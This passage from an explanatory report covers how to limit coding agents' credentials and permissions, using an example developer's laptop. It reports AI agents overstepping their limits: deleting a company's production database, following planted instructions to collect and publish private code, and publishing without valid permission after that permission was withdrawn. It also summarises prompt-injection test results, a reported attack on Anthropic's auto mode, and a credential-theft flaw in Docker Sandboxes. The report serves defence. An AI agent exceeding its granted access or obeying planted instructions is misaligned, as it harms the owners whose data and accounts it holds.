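Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests. The company still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

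Developers can do this by combining the controls. Anthropic lets them add "ask" rules, which require a person's approval for chosen actions even in auto mode. Ruth could require approval for every command that uses her cloud key and leave routine work to the reviewer. She would see few prompts, all about important actions. She might read them more carefully than the testers did, but nobody seems to have measured this.

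### No successes in 720 attempts

The August announcement reports prompt injection tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

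Auto mode itself adds only a little protection, because the latest Claude models resisted almost all attacks without its reviewer. With auto mode off and no approval prompts, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If three models each faced all 720 attempts, that would be two successes in 2,160.

Even if all *n* independent attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 720 attempts, this limit is 0.42%.

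The ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent, though. They share the same task and planted text, so a model that ignores the text once will probably ignore it again. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be 3/72, or about 4.2%, which is ten times higher.

The truth is probably in between. A common approximation for the number of independent attempts is:

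effective attempts = 720 ÷ (1 + 9*r*)

Here *r* measures how alike the outcomes within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. An *r* of 0.5 gives about 131 effective attempts and a limit of 2.3%. The real *r* can't be determined from the auto mode results because every attempt ended the same way. Lee and colleagues deal with the same problem by calculating their uncertainty from the variation between scenarios instead of counting every run as separate evidence. Trajectory Labs would have learned more from 720 different scenarios, but writing them would have taken far more work.

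All of these limits also assume that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, although real attackers can keep trying new ones.

### Rehberger's result and the cost of a sandbox

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claims to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, because a system can resist all 72 attacks in a fixed set and still fail almost every time against one outside it.

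Rehberger advises developers to run unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or other sandbox, restrict outbound network traffic, monitor the agents, and keep home directories, SSH keys and cloud credentials away from them. Willison agrees. Most of these measures still work even after a model has been fooled.

Restrictions can also make agents less effective and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 command-line tasks under different restrictions. The strictest setting combined a network allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Under it, each agent's completion rate fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible in that setting.

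Much of the drop in task success may come from removing administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of the tasks without restrictions, 56.6% as an ordinary user and 53.9% with the network and file limits added. Grok 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 73.0% as an ordinary user, then recovered slightly to 74.9% under the strictest setting, though its costs kept rising. The researchers ran each task only three times per setting, so small differences may be noise.

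Davidovich and colleagues didn't test the effect of withholding credentials. Ruth, at least, could leave out the cloud key without hindering her current task.

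## Narrower credentials, credential brokers and reversible actions

Leaving out the cloud key would take away the agent's most dangerous permissions. Ruth can also narrow the credentials that remain, keep them where the agent can't read them, and choose services that let her undo a deletion. Most of these measures still work when the model makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction.

### The example laptop with narrower access

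The agent now signs in as Ruth. She could instead give it its own identity at each service. On GitHub, she could register a GitHub App, which has its own permissions. Parkinson and colleagues point out that such an app can already issue tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and operations. In the staging database, she could create an account that can read and write test data but can't change settings or run programs on the server. She would replace the old password in the settings file with that account's password, and delete the account when the task ended. The agent would get no credential for the production database or the cloud account.

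A separate identity also makes the logs more useful. When the agent uses Ruth's token, GitHub's log attributes the agent's actions to Ruth. With a separate identity, a log could record the agent and its owner, along with the operation, resource, time and outcome. The agent must not be able to edit this log, so the service or a broker should keep it.

Parkinson and colleagues' weights (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering) allow a rough comparison of the two setups. The table uses the same invented figure of 30 repositories and counts the rest of the cloud account as one resource.

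| Resource | Old setup | What the task needs | New setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 120 | 4 | 4 |
| Staging database | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Production database | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of the cloud account | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 159 | 8 | 8 |
| Excess authority | 151 | | 0 |

The count of zero understates the excess access because the three classes are so broad. Fixing the test may mean changing two files, but the new token can change every file in the repository, including the scripts that build and release the software. If the new token still gave access to all 40 GitHub tools, the number of tool–repository pairs would fall from 1,200 to 40. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing a single repository, which takes one field on a form.

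Neither count includes how long an agent holds its authority, which Parkinson and colleagues suggest also measuring. If the old credentials sat in the container for an eight-hour working day, that would come to 159 × 8 = 1,272 unit-hours, compared with 8 unit-hours for a one-hour task in the new setup. A thief who copied the GitHub token in the new setup would also have at most an hour to use it.

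### Work that becomes harder

Some of Ruth's ordinary work would now take longer. If the test fails because of a bug in a shared library in another repository, the agent can report the bug but can't fix it until Ruth issues a second token. If a fault appears only in production, she has to collect the relevant logs herself and remove customers' details before the agent sees them.

Short-lived tokens also complicate long tasks. A one-hour token will expire partway through a three-hour job unless a program outside the agent keeps renewing it. Renewal lets the agent keep its access throughout the job, but a stolen copy of a token still expires within the hour.

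Deployment needs the cloud key, so Ruth would either deploy the software herself or start a separate session for it after reviewing the code. This is slower, but besides reducing permissions, it keeps the key to production out of the session that reads strangers' issues and installs their packages.

She could save one set of permissions for fixing tests and another for deploying, then choose between them when she starts the agent instead of setting them up each time.

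### A brokered request, step by step

Even a narrow token can leak if the agent can read it. A credential broker keeps the token outside the agent's environment. Suppose Ruth's agent has fixed the test and wants to open a pull request:

1. The agent names an approved service, GitHub, and describes the request. It supplies no token.
2. The broker looks up the address registered for that service and checks that the request is going there.
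3. The broker compares the operation with its rules. It might allow a pull request, refuse to delete a repository, and ask Ruth about anything else.
4. The broker adds the token and sends the request.
5. GitHub checks the token and replies.
6. The broker removes any secret from the reply and from its own logs, then gives the agent the result.

Kenney and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, not a model, make the decision in step 3 by checking the address, the type of request, the amount of data and the user's permissions.

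This check is harder for some services than others. Railway's interface uses GraphQL, a query language in which a request to read a setting and a request to delete a volume normally go to the same address. A broker that looked only at the address would treat them alike. To stop the deletion at PocketOS, a broker would have had to read the request's contents and recognise the operation.

### The September 2026 vault evaluation

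On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's broker, Corvic Security Vault. They ran code in the product's sandbox with access only to GitHub in one experiment and only to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in the other. Together the experiments had 16 scored probes in seven areas, and the researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

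All 16 gave the expected result. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable credential, and none of 12 common credential files existed. The researchers also contacted three echo services, which return whatever a caller sends them, and no credential came back. Two addresses where cloud machines can often obtain credentials didn't respond.

The researchers also checked that the sandbox had a working connection, since these results would mean little without one. They sent GitHub a request that required a sign-in, without putting a token in their code. GitHub accepted it and returned the account's identity, so the vault must have added the token on the way.

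The FRED request failed because the vault was set to put the key in a header, a labelled field sent with a request, but FRED expects the key in the request's address. Kenney and colleagues count this as a secure failure because nothing leaked. The failure also makes the experiment less informative, because FRED's reply doesn't show whether the vault attached a key at all. If it didn't, the echo services had nothing to reveal. The GitHub experiment is stronger evidence because it included a request that worked.

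The researchers acknowledge that sixteen hand-picked probes can't show how often a broker fails. They didn't test redirects, in which a website sends a request on to another address, or what happens if an attacker takes over an approved destination. They also didn't verify rules about operations, so the evaluation supports step 2 of the brokered request much better than step 3.

### Theft of a secret and misuse of a permission

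A broker prevents theft of a secret, but an agent can still misuse the access that the secret grants. For example, a broker that checked only where requests were going would still carry out a request to delete Ruth's production database.

Kenney and colleagues' own threat scores reflect this. They rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5, with and without the vault, and multiplied likelihood by impact to get each score. The table gives the scores for six of the threats.

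| Threat | Score without the vault | Score with the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent finds a credential where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong website | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| An outsider plants an instruction | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The scores are the vendor's judgements, not measurements, but the order is believable. A token that can write to 30 repositories can still do so when a broker holds it, so a broker is not a substitute for a narrower credential. If Ruth had time for only one change, removing the cloud key would protect her database better than moving it into a broker with no rules about deletion.

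### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A broker also becomes a target, because it holds every key and controls where each one goes. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in virtual machines, uses such a broker. The developer stores keys on the host, and the agent sends requests with a placeholder instead of the key. A program on the host substitutes the real key as the request leaves.

Developers can install a third party's agent configuration, called a kit. The kit lists the addresses that should receive each key, and the developer approves them. On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in this approval system (CVE-2026-136998). Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's description that the affected versions "recorded approved credential destinations but did not enforce them".

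The broker checked that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, but didn't check the address. If an update to the kit named a new address, the broker sent the real key there without asking again. In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, the researcher Peyton Kennedy describes how a malicious kit could get one legitimate approval and change the address later.

The failure was in the trusted program on the host. The virtual machine worked as intended; no agent had to escape from it, and the key never went inside. An allowlist wouldn't necessarily have helped, because an updated kit could also add its own server to the sandbox's list without a prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). The log showed the connection as allowed but didn't show that a key had gone with it.

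Kennedy demonstrated the flaw on one of the 13 built-in integrations that share the same code, using a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. The Hacker News knew of no attacks as of 1 December, and PCQuest notes that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. An attacker would have needed the developer to approve a kit and then launch a changed version of it. The approval system had existed only since 15 September, so the opportunity lasted about 11 weeks.

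Kennedy rates the flaw's severity at 6.9 on the newest version of a standard ten-point scale, while Docker rates it at 5.6. They disagree about whether the score should include harm to the account the stolen key gives access to. For a developer like Ruth, nearly all of the harm would be to that account.

The Corvic tests would probably not have caught a flaw like this. They checked where credentials went under a fixed configuration, and Docker's broker behaved correctly until the configuration changed. A better test would change the destination after approval and confirm that the broker refuses or prompts for approval again.

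A stolen key's value depends on its permissions. Two researchers at Stony Brook University planted decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic in 300 published container images, which are packaged copies of software. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that thieves emptied the balances of the unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys. In the second round, some keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model. Docker Sandboxes by default shares the same stored keys with every sandbox on a machine, so separate, restricted keys would have limited the damage there too.

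### Agent Authenticator

In the Docker case, the broker sent a secret that would have worked for anyone who received it. Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposes replacing such secrets with keys that can't leave the machine. His design, Agent Authenticator, borrows from passkeys, which let people sign in to a website with a key stored on their phone or computer instead of a password. Existing passkeys don't suit agents because they require a human gesture at every sign-in.

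In Ganesan's design, a separate program on Ruth's laptop creates a different key for each service and keeps the keys in the laptop's security chip. Ruth uses her own passkey to sign a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. When the agent wants to contact GitHub, the program checks the mandate and uses the GitHub key to sign a challenge from GitHub. GitHub then issues a short-lived token that works only with that key. The harness supplies the website's address from the live connection, so the agent can't misstate it.

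For a high-risk action, the program sends a summary to Ruth's phone. Her approval covers only that action, and nobody can reuse it. The program also keeps a signed record of every action it allows or refuses, naming the agent and the person whose mandate covered it. Somebody with administrator rights could stop the recording, but that would leave a visible gap.

This would prevent the kind of theft Kennedy found, at least for services that adopted it. The agent would have no reusable secret to send, and a signature meant for GitHub is useless to any other server. But the agent could still misuse whatever the mandate allows. If Ruth signed a mandate that covered her whole cloud account, the agent could delete the database unless she had marked deletions as needing approval.

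Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design, so nobody has tested it on a working system or measured its speed or how people would use it. He judged from incident reports that it would have blocked or contained five known incidents. He also acknowledges a gap on ordinary laptops. The chip prevents anyone from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malware running as Ruth might get the authenticator to sign something. The design also needs services to accept the new kind of sign-in, and falls back on a broker with ordinary tokens for those that don't.

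### Elastic least privilege

Ruth's narrow setup depends on her knowing what the task needs before it begins. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege for tasks whose needs change. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a short time, within limits its owner has set. A program outside the agent, called the issuer, grants and withdraws the permissions.

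Each borrowed permission has a price, which the agent pays from a budget that slowly refills. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the formula is:

cost per minute = *s* × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions)

where *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *φ*)

The weights are again 1, 3 and 9. *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. Following Meta's Rule of Two, the forbidden combination here is untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send something outside. *s* is 1.5 when the session contains one of these and 3 when it contains two. The issuer refuses any request that would complete the combination, regardless of the agent's remaining budget. Each element counts for the rest of the session once it is present, so an agent can't read private data, give up the permission and then publish what it read.

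Unlike older schemes that priced access for people, this one shows the model the cost of each option and of unused permissions while it plans. In the worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access and holds both for another six minutes at about 14 units a minute. The total is 93 units. Requesting both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have cost 240.

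In a second example, an agent follows a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. It borrows access to one private repository a minute, and each loan uses more of its budget than the last. Four minutes after it starts collecting, it tries to post publicly, and the rule against the forbidden combination prevents the leak by blocking the post. The budget wouldn't have prevented the leak, because it only stops the agent from borrowing a ninth repository, when the agent already has private code.

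These examples come from a short simulation with numbers that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They don't know whether a model would respond to the prices. It might ignore them, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. They propose comparing an agent that only sees the prices with one that also has an enforced budget. The models tested by Yang and colleagues readily chose a broad tool after an error, so it would be useful to know whether a visible price changes that choice.

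The limits would hold even if the model ignored the prices, but only if every route to a service went through the issuer. On Ruth's laptop now, the agent could bypass the system by using the cloud key in its environment variables. She would have to remove the ambient credentials first, which would help her even if nobody built the rest.

The fixed rule would also block some legitimate work. For example, an agent that had read both public issues and private code couldn't move part of that code into a public project, even if Ruth wanted it to, unless she approved an exception.

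### Delayed deletion at Railway

Services can limit the damage from a bad request even when the credential permits it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to volumes deleted through its programming interface. Railway's *Changelog #0288* describes the aim as preventing a runaway script or an overeager agent from wiping out data with one request. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

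The same two-day delay applies whether the request comes from an overeager agent, a mistaken one or a thief with a stolen token, so it works without any judgement about who sent the request or why. It also causes little inconvenience in ordinary use, since few people need a volume deleted immediately.

Delaying a deletion helps only if somebody notices it in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday, so a 48-hour delay would have ended that Sunday. Crane noticed almost at once because his customers couldn't work. If an agent deleted an archive that people open once a month, they might not notice until the delay had ended. Alerting the owner whenever a deletion begins would solve most of this problem.

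Delaying volume deletion also doesn't protect against changes inside a volume. If Ruth's agent cleared the production tables with an ordinary database command, there would be no pending deletion to cancel, and she would need a backup to recover the data.

Railway's dashboard applies the same idea to smaller changes. It collects a user's edits, shows the differences, and changes nothing until the user deploys them. Railway's own agent has to stage destructive operations the same way. Changes that an outside agent makes through the programming interface may not get the same review, so Ruth should check whether the protections she has seen on a service's website also apply to requests made with a token before she relies on them.

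### Approval that an agent can't give itself

A confirmation step is another option, but it is a weak check if the agent can complete it. Some websites ask the user to type a project's name before deleting it. This makes a person pause, but an agent can type the name too. A stronger check requires something the agent doesn't have, such as the user's phone.

The service must also check that the approval still applies. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. The Docker flaw is similar, since an old approval stayed in force after the kit changed its destination.

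Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check, when it makes a change, that this exact change is currently approved. He tested this with agents that fixed bugs and then published the result. In 12 runs, the owner withdrew permission to publish to production while the agent was working, without telling it. A service that checked only the state of the files accepted all 12 publications, while one that checked the approval accepted none. With the approval check, the agent published to staging instead in 11 of the 12 cases, which its instructions had named as an alternative.

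The check took less than a thousandth of a second on average, too little to be a reason against using it. Getting services to add it is harder, because every route to the protected data must include it. An older route without the check would let requests bypass it, much as requests through Railway's older route skipped the delay that its dashboard enforced.

In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents that received timely notice of a new restriction usually respected it. Without a notice, all five models he tested usually finished the task without valid permission, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the restriction. Telling an agent about a new restriction is useful, but the service shouldn't depend on the agent to look for one.

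### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup protects Ruth only if no credential within the agent's reach can delete it. The excess-authority calculation can test for this. If any permission in the set allows deleting the backup, the same incident could destroy both the backup and the original.

Her cloud key can delete anything in the company's cloud account, so backups stored there would fail the test. A copy with a different provider would pass if the password for it isn't on the laptop. The backup program could have permission to add new copies but not to remove old ones. Railway's copies at another site saved Crane's data for a similar reason.

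A backup can't restore data added after it was made, so with nightly backups Ruth could lose up to a day of customers' records. PocketOS could at first restore only a three-month-old copy. Ruth should also practise restoring a backup, because an untested one may turn out to be incomplete.

### Why a leak can't be undone

None of these measures can make leaked information secret again. Ruth can restore a customer list that an agent deletes, but if the agent sends the list to a stranger, she can't undo the disclosure. Replacing a leaked key prevents further use, but it doesn't reverse anything the thief has already done.

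A leaked secret has no equivalent of a 48-hour delay, and there may be almost no time to react. In the first round of the Stony Brook experiment, half of the Amazon keys had been tried within 51 seconds of publication, and all 100 within 15 minutes. Help Net Security reports that the fastest attempt came in under eight seconds. These keys were in public images that bots watch constantly, so a key in a private log might last longer.

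Ruth should therefore treat data loss and leaks differently. A delay and a separate backup let her give the agent some freedom with data she could lose, but if data must not leak, she has to prevent access to it or block the routes out. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about their own budget, which limits how much an agent can reach and for how long, but not what somebody does with private data once it is out.

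### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

Standards bodies recommend much the same measures. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, issued guidance on language models in 2025. Kenney and colleagues summarise it as saying that developers should handle privileged functions in code instead of giving tokens to the model, run tools with the user's permissions, and grant the smallest scope that works. The first entry in OWASP's list of MCP risks covers mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets, including long-lived tokens and secrets that remain in a model's memory or in logs.

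The generative AI profile from NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes the risks of planted instructions. Ganesan, citing a 2026 concept paper and a summary of the comments on it, reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has also begun a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. A concept paper sets out what a project will study and comes before finished guidance.

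Choosing the smallest scope for a task is sound advice, but a developer can choose only from the scopes a service offers. Railway, for example, apparently had no token limited to domain operations.

### Friction and the return to broad tokens

Narrow access helps only if developers keep using it. After a few interruptions for missing permissions, many will create one broad token and leave it in place.

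This is a serious objection, though neither Parkinson and colleagues nor Railway report how many developers go back to broad tokens. The interruptions may also take less time than they seem to. Suppose Ruth gives her agent ten tasks a day, two of them need an extra permission, and each permission takes her three minutes to arrange. She would lose six minutes a day, plus any time the agent spent waiting for her.

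Railway's account describes a somewhat different problem. Abdelwahab blames the token screen for steering users towards the broadest token, and doesn't say that Crane tried a narrow one and gave up on it. A service can fix this design fault by offering the narrow token first and requiring extra steps to get the broad one.

Railway has made the narrow option easier for agents that connect through its MCP server. The developer signs in through a browser and selects the workspaces and projects the agent may use. Railway then issues short-lived tokens, and the developer has no token to copy or save on disk. This is safer and less work than creating a broad token by hand. An agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he claims that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Developers in a hurry may also select every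 project.

Some friction will remain, because nobody can predict everything a task will need. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using the log to reduce this friction over time. If an agent has borrowed the same permission in most of its recent tasks, the system proposes adding it to the baseline. It also proposes removing permissions the agent no longer uses, and the owner decides in both cases.

Ruth could do this by hand once a month. If she saw in the log that her agent had needed the shared library's repository in eight of its last ten tasks, she could reasonably add read access to it. She should be slower to add the cloud key, however often she deploys, because a permission the agent needs often may still be unsafe to leave in place between uses.
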